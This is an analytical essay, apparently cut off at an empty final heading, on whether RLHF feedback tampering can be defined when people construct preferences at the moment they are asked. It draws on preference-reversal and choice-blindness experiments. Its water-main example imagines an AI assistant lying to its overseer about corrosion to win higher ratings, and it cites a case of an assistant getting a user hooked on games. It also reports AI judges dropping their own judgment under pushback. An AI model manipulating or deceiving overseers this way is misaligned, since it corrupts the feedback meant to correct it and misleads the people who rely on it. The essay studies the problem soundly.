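# Whether human feedback has an uncorrupted baseline when preferences are constructed at elicitation

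## Human feedback, tampering and the need for a baseline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a goal written by a programmer. Developers use it mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. But a system that can influence the people who judge it can change its own feedback, which researchers call feedback tampering. To say that an AI has tampered with someone's judgment, one seems to need a baseline, meaning the judgment the person would have given if the AI had not interfered. However, psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked for one. In such cases it is unclear what the AI is supposed to have interfered with.

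### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly reward the model for passing the check. Human comparisons remain important for style, tone and safety, which can't be checked this way.

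Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the approach could work with modern neural networks. A "human overseer" watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better clip in each pair. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and about an hour of judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

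To turn choices into scores, they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that is still the standard one. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater picks A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, which in practice means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))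 over all pairs.

Reading the fitted scores as the rater's preferences assumes that the rater has a score for each answer before being asked. It also assumes that the score stays the same regardless of what the answer is compared with, which answer comes first and how the question is worded. Psychologists use the term "procedure invariance" for the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. On this account, a rater who chooses A on Monday and B on Tuesday is reading the same fixed scores with some noise.

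Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the overseer answered at random. Overseers could also call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split but discarded "cannot compare", so the only answer that reported having no preference did not affect the reward model. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to this kind of modelling in general, which they say treats preferences as static, complete, free of context and free of social influence. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent.

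Part of the assumption can be tested. If a single score lies behind every choice, the log odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over another) must add up, so a gap of 1 between A and B and a gap of 1 between B and C require a gap of 2 between A and C. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes departed from this rule in cycles, by more than sampling noise could explain. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the rule fails, training still returns the set of scores closest to the data. Those scores can rank answers wrongly. In an example of Xing's, raters prefer the best of three answers to each of the others by about 60 to 40, and prefer the second-best to the worst by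 88 to 12. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the fitted scores rank the second-best answer first.

Xing's explanation is that raters have limited attention. Two answers may split the vote because they are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that few raters notice. Xing writes the observed log odds as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after full deliberation, β is the attention that the difference receives, and η collects the effects of order, habit and salience. Comparisons alone cannot separate the three quantities, however many a developer collects. This matters for tampering because an AI that controls how its work is presented can change β or η without changing Δ, and the reward model cannot detect this. The analysis assumes, however, that Δ exists.

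### Two plans and an assistant

Suppose an overseer must choose between two plans for a leaking water main that cost the same. Repairing the pipe closes a road for one week and should make the pipe last another ten years. Replacing it closes the road for six weeks, and the new pipe should last fifty years. An AI assistant explains the plans and decides what to explain and in what order. The overseer's choice then becomes training data for the assistant.

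In one version of the story, the assistant points out that the repair plan depends on a part the supplier no longer makes. The overseer calls the supplier, confirms this and chooses replacement. The assistant has changed the overseer's judgment, but this looks like informing, because the overseer learned something relevant and was able to check it.

In another version, a survey has found corrosion all along the pipe, so a repair would fail within a year. The assistant manages short jobs better and gets higher ratings for them. It reports that the survey found no corrosion, and the overseer chooses repair. This looks like tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a personal assistant gets its user hooked on games because the resulting preferences are easier to predict and satisfy.

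The third version is harder to classify. The assistant describes both plans truthfully and fully, but the overseer has never had to weigh a closed road against the life of a pipe. The overseer chooses replacement if the assistant begins with how long each pipe will last, and repair if it begins with the road. The assistant has to put one of them first. If a coin toss had settled the order, few people would complain. If training had favoured the order that leads to short jobs, many would, although the overseer would have read the same page. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that such cases are the norm, because asking for a preference already intervenes in how it forms and no system that structures an interaction is neutral.

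### The argument that tampering is undefined

The difficulty can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Tampering is a departure from the feedback that a person would otherwise have given.
2. Some preferences do not exist until somebody elicits them.
3. For those preferences, there is no feedback that the person would otherwise have given.
4. So tampering with those preferences is undefined.

A critic can deny step 1 by defining tampering without reference to what the person would have said. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) come close to this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They hold that an agent tampers when its influence breaks the conditions under which the user expected the reward function to match the intended one. If one condition is that the assistant reports surveys truthfully, the lie about corrosion breaks it, whatever the overseer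 would have chosen otherwise. Kanwal and Tran also do not rely on a fixed prior preference, and their criteria include whether the person endorses the change on reflection. Under both approaches, somebody has to choose the conditions or the criteria, and a rule about which fact an assistant should mention first is about as hard to justify as a verdict on the third version of the story.

Step 2 is difficult to reject outright because it is limited to "some" preferences. Experiments support it by showing, for example, that people can choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. It is less clear how many preferences it applies to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of RLHF wrongly takes raters' answers for preferences, but they accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable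 ones. They are concerned about ambiguous and value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. Tan and colleagues suggest a different reservation. If people construct preferences out of reasons and values, those reasons and values may exist beforehand even where the ranking does not, and an AI could interfere with them.

Step 3 is the weakest, because it does not follow from step 2. The overseer had no preference between the plans before anyone asked, but would still have given some answer had the assistant kept silent, or had a colleague explained the plans. There are too many such answers, one for each way of asking, but it might help to treat them as a distribution. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak, measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. An assistant that lowered this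 figure to 20% would have caused a definite change in the distribution. But the 75% depends on which contexts one counts and how often each occurs, and the assistant's presentation is one of those contexts.

The argument can be repaired by changing step 3 to the claim that there is no *single* answer the person would otherwise have given. It then follows that whether an AI has tampered with a constructed preference depends on the comparison one chooses, and that this choice needs a defence. This conclusion is weaker than the original and more plausible. Even the original would have shown only that "departure from a baseline" is the wrong description of what is bad about the influence, not that the influence is harmless.

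### Four candidate baselines

The literature offers four main candidates for the comparison.

- Earlier preferences are those that the person held before the AI had any influence on them.
- Preferences without the AI are those that the person would have formed had the AI done nothing or followed some fixed and harmless policy, an idea that Everitt and colleagues build into one of their designs.
- Preferences after ideal reflection are those that the person would reach after taking in everything relevant, and Xing's "deliberative reward" is of this kind.
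- Preferences that survive every reasonable way of asking are those that stay the same when the wording, the order or the occasion changes, which is roughly what Ghafouri and colleagues propose to test for.

Authors sometimes combine the earlier baseline with the ideal one. Kumar and colleagues, who concede that tampering is tricky to define, measure their personal assistant against the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". That phrase relies on the notion of manipulation, which a baseline was supposed to explain.

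When the assistant lies about the corrosion, the overseer would presumably choose replacement after reflecting on the true survey, or when asked in any honest way. The candidate baselines give different results when the assistant's statements are true and only their order is in question. The overseer had no earlier preference. Without the assistant, the overseer would have read a report by an engineer, who also had to put something first. Ideal reflection might favor one plan or leave the two level. If the overseer were asked in several ways, the choice would flip with the order of the statements. This would indicate no stable preference and give the developer at least a reason not to train on the answer.

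### Questions of fact and questions of value

The argument is much weaker when feedback concerns a question with a correct answer. In the RLHF Book, Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. *Lecture 8* of the book's teaching material describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer".

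Whether the pipe is corroded is a question of fact, so the overseer's belief can be judged against the state of the pipe, even if the overseer had no opinion about it until the assistant brought it up. One can say that the lie moved this belief away from the truth without knowing what the overseer would otherwise have believed. Truth is not a complete test, though, because an assistant could bring someone to a correct belief by inventing an expert who endorses it, and many people would object to that method. Whether forty more years of service are worth five more weeks of closed road is a question of value. Some philosophers hold that such questions also have correct answers, but a developer has no survey to consult for them, and the four-step argument keeps most of its force here.

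Ordinary feedback mixes factual judgments with values. A rater who calls one answer more helpful is judging both whether it is accurate and what counts as help. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An answer can also win a comparison without being correct. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong and the rater may simply have picked the less bad one. The reward model receives the same label whether an overseer chooses the repair plan believing that the rest of the pipe is sound, or knows that it is not and cares more about the road.

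## Laboratory experiments in which the way of asking changes the preference

Psychologists began to test procedure invariance in the late 1960s by asking people about the same gambles in different ways. Gambles are useful for this because they have only a few parts and their average value is easy to calculate.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared how people choose between two bets with how they price each one. Every pair contained a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large win. The researchers expected probabilities to matter more in choices and amounts of money to matter more in prices. If so, the same person might choose the P bet but ask a higher price for the $ bet.

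They later repeated the experiment in the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who staked their own money. Their report, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), which a journal published in 1973, lists this pair:

- The P bet wins 12 chips with probability 11/12 and otherwise loses 24.
- The $ bet wins 79 chips with probability 2/12 and otherwise loses 5.

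The expected value of a bet is its average result over many rounds:

P bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 108 / 12 = 9 chips

$ bet: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 108 / 12 = 9 chips

The bets are worth the same on average, and a player can reasonably prefer the P bet for its safety or the $ bet for its prize. But a player who prefers the P bet should not set a higher price on the $ bet. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% set a higher price on the $ bet. Of the players who chose the P bet, 87% set a higher price on the $ bet.

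To get honest prices, the researchers used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The player names the lowest price at which they would sell the bet, and a spin of the roulette wheel determines an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the player sells at the offer. Otherwise the player plays the bet. A player who names too high a price may miss a good offer, and one who names too low a price may sell for less than the bet is worth to them, so the best strategy is to name the exact value.

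The table gives the reversals in the three experiments of 1971 and in the casino, for bets that win money on average.

| Experiment | Participants | Kind of price | Stakes | Priced the $ bet higher after choosing the P bet | Priced the P bet higher after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | 173 students | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | 66 students | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
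| 1971, third | 14 students | selling | real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino | 44 players | selling | real | 81% | 10% |

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Those who chose the P bet and later reversed gave an average rating of 3.10, compared with 3.06 for those who chose it and stayed consistent.

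Noise, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for, is a more serious alternative explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a person truly prefers the P bet with probability p in both tasks, but gives the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. The probability of the predicted reversal then exceeds that of the opposite one by (2p − 1)(s − r). In the first experiment, the predicted reversal made up 42.5% of all responses and the opposite one 3.1%. To fit the full set of responses, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25. Fitting the other two experiments also required impossible values. These results rule out only a simple kind of noise, and Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining randomness in choice with an effect of the way people respond.

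The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, made by turning wins into losses. Because the large sum in the $ bet was now a loss, the researchers predicted that players would choose the $ bet and then pay more to get rid of it. Players did so in 85 of the 112 cases in which they had chosen it. This counts against the idea that people ask high prices only because they enjoy playing, since that habit would have made these reversals less common. However, the researchers left out 182 of the 530 pairs of responses to losing bets, mostly because players had treated one bet as attractive and the other as unattractive.

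A player with inconsistent preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a player prefers the P bet but values it at 10 chips and the $ bet at 20. The dealer sells the player the $ bet for 20 chips, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 10. The player now has no bet and 10 fewer chips, and the dealer can start again. After the third experiment of 1971, the experimenter interviewed eleven participants whose preferences had reversed and urged them to change their answers. Six changed them after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

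### The economists' controls

If a person's order of preference depends on how the question is asked, economists can't assume that a purchase reveals what the buyer prefers. David Grether and Charles Plott therefore ran experiments that they described, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". As Slovic recounts, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that people might behave oddly when the experimenter is a psychologist. They offered real incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in participants' wealth, and let participants say that they were indifferent. They also tested whether participants were bargaining when they named a price, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained.

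Reilly (1982) raised the stakes by placing the money on a desk in front of each participant and increasing the possible losses. This lowered the rate of reversals somewhat, but many people still reversed. Markets had more effect. Slovic credits Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether with eliminating reversals in markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Collins and James write only that Cox and Grether reduced them. Economists who think people discover their preferences through practice can cite these results, but people who lose money by giving inconsistent answers might simply learn to give consistent ones.

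### Why the answers differ

A reversal might come from circular preferences rather than the change of task. Someone could prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to a sum of cash, and the same cash to the P bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested for this in *The causes of preference reversal* by offering cash as well. The player in the earlier example, who chooses the P bet but values it at 10 chips and the $ bet at 20, would also choose between 15 chips and each bet. A player who takes the 15 chips over the $ bet has overpriced the $ bet, and one who takes the P bet over the 15 chips has underpriced the P bet. If the player takes the $ bet over the chips and the chips over the P bet, the preferences are circular. People reversed at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences, while nearly two thirds came from overpricing the $ bet alone.

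The proposed explanation is compatibility, which means that a feature of an option gets more weight when it resembles the answer people have to give. When people price a bet, they start from the prize because both are in dollars, then adjust downwards too little for the chance of losing. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested this by replacing the money with prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility also predicts reversals when there is no risk. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

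Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed a more general account, called contingent weighting. An option with two attributes x and y has the value αF(x) + βG(y), where F and G convert each attribute into value and α and β are weights that depend on the task. In a choice, people give extra weight to the attribute they consider more important, because being better on it is a good reason for choosing an option and is easy to defend. When they instead fill in a missing number to make two options equally good, they must work out a trade-off. In one problem, 67% of people chose the road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing number, and only 4% of the choices inferred from their answers favoured that programme.

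The overseer of the leaking water main could give conflicting answers in the same way. If the assistant asks for a choice between replacement and repair, the overseer might choose replacement because the life of the pipe seems more important than the closed road. If the assistant instead asks how long the replacement could close the road before it was no better than the repair, the overseer might say four weeks. Replacement takes six, so this answer implies a preference for repair, even though the assistant supplied the same facts both times.

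Irwin and colleagues (1993) found a similar split in a question about public goods. People tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference between choosing and pricing.

The number of options people see at once also affects their preferences, even when the question stays the same. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a study in which participants said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, on average $33,200 against $31,200. Among people who saw only one candidate, the average offer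 was higher for the one with better grades, at $32,700 against $26,800.

Hsee and colleagues explain this by how easily people can judge an attribute on its own. Most students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent grade, but few know whether 70 programs is a lot. When they see 10 next to 70, they understand the difference and give it more weight. On this account, evaluators learn something from the side-by-side comparison. Someone who always cared about experience could produce the same reversal, because they couldn't tell how experienced a candidate was from a single number.

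According to query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, people value something by asking their own memory a series of questions, and the answers to the first questions make it harder to recall answers to the later ones. Someone who owns a mug first thinks of reasons to keep it, while someone who might receive it first thinks of reasons to prefer the money, so the owner asks for more. When the researchers had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the difference in value disappeared. An assistant that mentions the life of the pipe first may therefore affect which other reasons the overseer can recall, as well as emphasising that one.

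People also change how much they like the features of their options as they approach a decision. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute, before they knew of any offers. The students then chose between one offer with a short commute and a private office and another with better pay and more holiday. When they rated the same features again, they liked the advantages of the chosen job more and minded its drawbacks less. Earlier experiments had found that most of this shift happens before people announce a decision, so it isn't just a justification made afterwards.

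After a week, the students' ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to their original level. In a second experiment, with 82 students, they returned in less than 15 minutes. Ratings of importance recovered less fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, the weight that students gave to the aspects on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57, and was still only 4.75 a week later. So for most of what Simon and colleagues measured, students had an earlier judgment and returned to it. But that judgment was about offices and commutes, and the students had not compared the two jobs before the experiment.

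### Framing and arbitrary prices

Experimenters can also keep the task the same and change the description. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 study, the best-known framing experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, compared with 22% when it was described as "400 people will die". The outcomes are the same, although a reader might take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples in 2014 and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

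Anchoring experiments introduce a number that has nothing to do with the option. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But the number hardly affected how students ranked the keyboard against a cordless trackball, since more than 95% valued the keyboard more.

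People's valuations of a keyboard might still be guided by its market price, so the researchers turned to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. A third group got no such question. Everyone then named the payment they required for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40, and the gap did not narrow over nine rounds. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, in nearly the same proportions, so anyone who saw only one group's prices would have thought they came from a stable preference.

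Ariely and colleagues conclude that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one for an arbitrary reason, and then keep later answers consistent with it. In another experiment, they asked 44 people about 10, 50 and 90 cents, in ascending or descending order, with a different noise each time. For the third noise, people who had started at 90 cents and had just considered 10 asked for 63 cents, while people who had started at 10 and had just considered 90 asked for 45, so the first anchor mattered more than the latest one. Auctions didn't remove the effect. Bids within each group moved closer together, but around a level that depended on the group's anchor.

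These results suggest that consistent judgments don't prove that raters had their preferences before the session. Their comparisons may pass the test that log odds add up, and a single score may describe them well, even if the raters acquired that score from an accident early in the session. An AI that slightly influenced the first judgments could affect many later ones without making them inconsistent.

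The effect on prices has not always replicated at its original strength. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with the noises, found a much weaker effect of the anchor, and warned against relying on first reports of surprising findings. Their warning rests on a calculation. If π is the probability that an effect is real before anyone tests it, α is the rate of false positives, and 1 − β is the probability of detecting a real effect, then the probability that a significant result is true is

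(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + απ′], where π′ = 1 − π

If a surprising effect has a prior probability of π = 0.1, and the experiment uses the usual α of 0.05 and has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a positive result raises the probability that the effect is real to 64%. A second independent success would raise it to about 97%. On this reasoning, the evidence from one striking experiment is weak but becomes strong after a few successful replications.

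Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, reply that the new results were entirely consistent with the original and that Maniadis and colleagues had misdiagnosed a failure. They point out that the original paper reported the effect in five studies and that the replication reran only one. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found that anchors have a moderate average effect on the prices people state. Arbitrary numbers probably do affect valuations, but the threefold differences in the business school are not typical. The evidence for the original reversals between choices and prices is stronger, because sceptics reproduced them repeatedly.

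### What a reversal can establish

The experiments show that answers depend on the procedure, but not that people had no preference beforehand. Slovic finds the research most compatible with the view that people construct values when asked, rather than the view that values already exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some bias. But the prices people set and the choices they make could also disagree because both are faulty measures of the same existing preference, just as two faulty thermometers can give different readings for the same patient.

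Lichtenstein and Slovic seem to have held something like the thermometer view at first. In the casino report, they write that people under strain may use strategies that "do an injustice to [their] underlying system of values". Slovic later cited the same experiment as evidence for construction. Choosing between these readings requires another kind of evidence, such as experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made.

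The rate of reversals is also a poor measure of how often people lack a preference, because the researchers built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values and looked for the features that made people reverse. In the second experiment of 1971, the most effective pair produced reversals in 40 of 66 people. Nobody would expect such a rate if one bet were better in every respect. Some experiments, including those on road safety and programmers, compared different groups of people, so they show that average answers changed with the procedure but don't identify any individual who held both preferences.

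People seem to construct mainly the trade-off between considerations. The gamblers presumably all wanted more money and better odds, but they had no settled rate for exchanging one for the other. Experience may supply such a rate. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) gave 84 students practice with noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some only read descriptions or listened, while others chose between pairs. The students who had to make hard trade-offs developed stable preferences fastest. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they enter an unfamiliar domain and rely more on existing ones later.

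The anchoring experiments also bear on the argument that tampering is undefined, because the researchers measured the influence of an arbitrary number without knowing anyone's true price. They did this by assigning people at random to different anchors. The third group, which considered no price before the main task, asked for 44 cents on average, so the 50-cent anchor had raised the average by 16 cents. A developer could similarly compare overseers with and without an AI assistant, as long as both groups were asked in the same way. But the third group's prices were not free of influence, because its members, like everyone else, had seen a display of possible payments from 5 to 100 cents. The comparison isolates the effect of the anchor but does not show whether 44 cents was what the noise was really worth to them.

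### From gambles to AI outputs

Rating an AI's answers most resembles these tasks when the answers are about equally good and differ in ways that are hard to trade off. One answer may be more thorough and the other easier to read, much as one bet has better odds and the other a larger prize. Near ties may be common in training data, because two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often close in quality. A rater who compares two answers side by side evaluates them jointly, while a user who approves or rejects a single reply evaluates it separately. If the findings of Hsee and colleagues carry over, a quality that is hard to judge in a single answer, such as completeness, will count for more in the side-by-side comparison.

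Some of the experiments carry over less well. Raters rarely name a price, so the strongest form of compatibility, between a prize in dollars and a price in dollars, has no obvious counterpart. The anchors used by Ariely and colleagues moved prices much more than rankings, which suggests that arbitrary influences affect numerical scores more than they affect comparisons. Professional raters also judge many answers, and practice may make their judgments more consistent, though it could do so by reinforcing whatever they picked up first.

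The cause of a reversal is also harder to identify with AI outputs than with gambles. The casino players knew every probability and payoff, so a reversal could not come from a hidden fact about the bet. A rater of AI outputs may prefer an answer because they overlooked an error in it, then prefer the other when a side-by-side comparison exposes the error. That rater has corrected a factual mistake, and their values may have stayed the same throughout.

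## Experiments that swap people's answers without telling them

Preference reversals don't settle whether people had a preference beforehand. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden instead let people make a choice, secretly replaced it with the opposite one, and checked whether anyone objected. We might expect people to notice the swap if their choices came from a stored ranking. The researchers call the failure to notice "choice blindness".

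### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph. After the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card to the participant, who picked it up and saw the face they had just rejected. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen that face.

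Participants objected to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Even when the two faces looked quite different and people could take as long as they liked, they objected to no more than 27%. The overall figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said she had picked her for her dark hair. But another praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. That description fit only the original choice, so some memory of it had survived.

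When the researchers described such a swap to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice one. Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most people would have spotted the swaps if the task had been to look for them. The experiment therefore measures what people notice when they have no reason to suspect a swap.

### Moral and political answers

Few people care much which stranger's face they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated topical issues. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had peeled off and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor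 email now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting those they identified only afterwards. Of all participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with stronger views corrected more often, but participants still missed 31% of reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that an attitude isn't real if the person holding it will defend the opposite a moment later, because that would mean about half of Swedes had no view on the most visible moral issues of the day.

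Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, the group tried a similar trick on voters (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). They asked people how they intended to vote and what they thought about 12 issues that divided the left from the right. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved towards the false score by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, and one in ten participants switched sides completely. In a control group of 47, voting intentions moved an average of 2 points towards the true score.

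People who have political views can still shift in this way. If a voter believes the false score, they think the other side agrees with them on most issues, and it's reasonable to reconsider a vote on that basis. The overseer who believed the false report about corrosion was in a similar position.

The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, interviewed 56 people before the 2015 presidential election. The participants missed 60% of the swaps, but none of those who had favoured a candidate changed their vote. In an online version that about 3,100 people completed, participants let 55% of swaps pass. Of those who saw swapped answers, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also reported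 less confidence in swapped answers than in their own, even when they did not ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection".

The best evidence on whether swaps have lasting effects comes from Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants rated political statements on a tablet, which moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. They then reviewed four answers, including the two altered ones. Some participants only confirmed each answer, while others were also asked to explain it. Participants accepted about half of the swaps. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

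In the first experiment, when people had accepted a swap, 73% of their new ratings were on the false side of the scale after a few minutes and 41% after a week. For statements the tablet had not swapped, 11% and 12% of ratings changed sides. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people probably accepted swaps more often where their views were weak to begin with. However, the tablet randomly chose which statements to swap, so comparing all swapped statements with all unswapped ones, whether or not people noticed, avoids this problem. Measured this way, a swap moved ratings towards the false answer by about 13 points out of 100 after a few minutes and 5 after a week in the first experiment, and by 12 and 7 in the second.

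Strandberg and colleagues also found that people who accepted a swap and explained it moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it. This result is less reliable because it again leaves out everyone who made a correction. Across all swaps, explaining added only about 3 points, which could be chance. With faces, the change in preference may not last. Strandberg and colleagues note that Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a change shortly after the swap but none a week later.

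### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of judgment that RLHF uses. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to choose the better AI answer in 20 pairs. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

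Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other explanation, which wrongly calls Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Such clear cases were a minority. Wu had AI models sort the written reasons and checked the results by hand. In 21% of the swaps, the reason referred to something in the answer on the screen. In 34.5%, it referred to something in the answer the participant had chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

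The participants' real choices matched the dataset's existing labels in only 56.1% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters 63% of the time. Many of the pairs may have been nearly tied, or the participants may have paid little attention, and either would make a swap easy to miss.

### AI judges

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper. Wu tested fifteen of these models on 200 pairs of answers. After each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, Wu thanked it for choosing the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

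This was an easy test, because the model's own reasons were still in the text it was responding to. When Wu had the models state only a choice, without reasons, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that these four had been comparing the claim with their earlier wording. Six other models caught nearly every false claim, with or without stated reasons.

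In another version, the message described the model's choice correctly but added, without giving an argument, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of cases. Choice blindness can't explain this, since the message stated the original choice. The result suggests that a model can keep track of its judgment and still abandon it when someone disagrees. The tested models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are older or smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

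### Training on reversed labels

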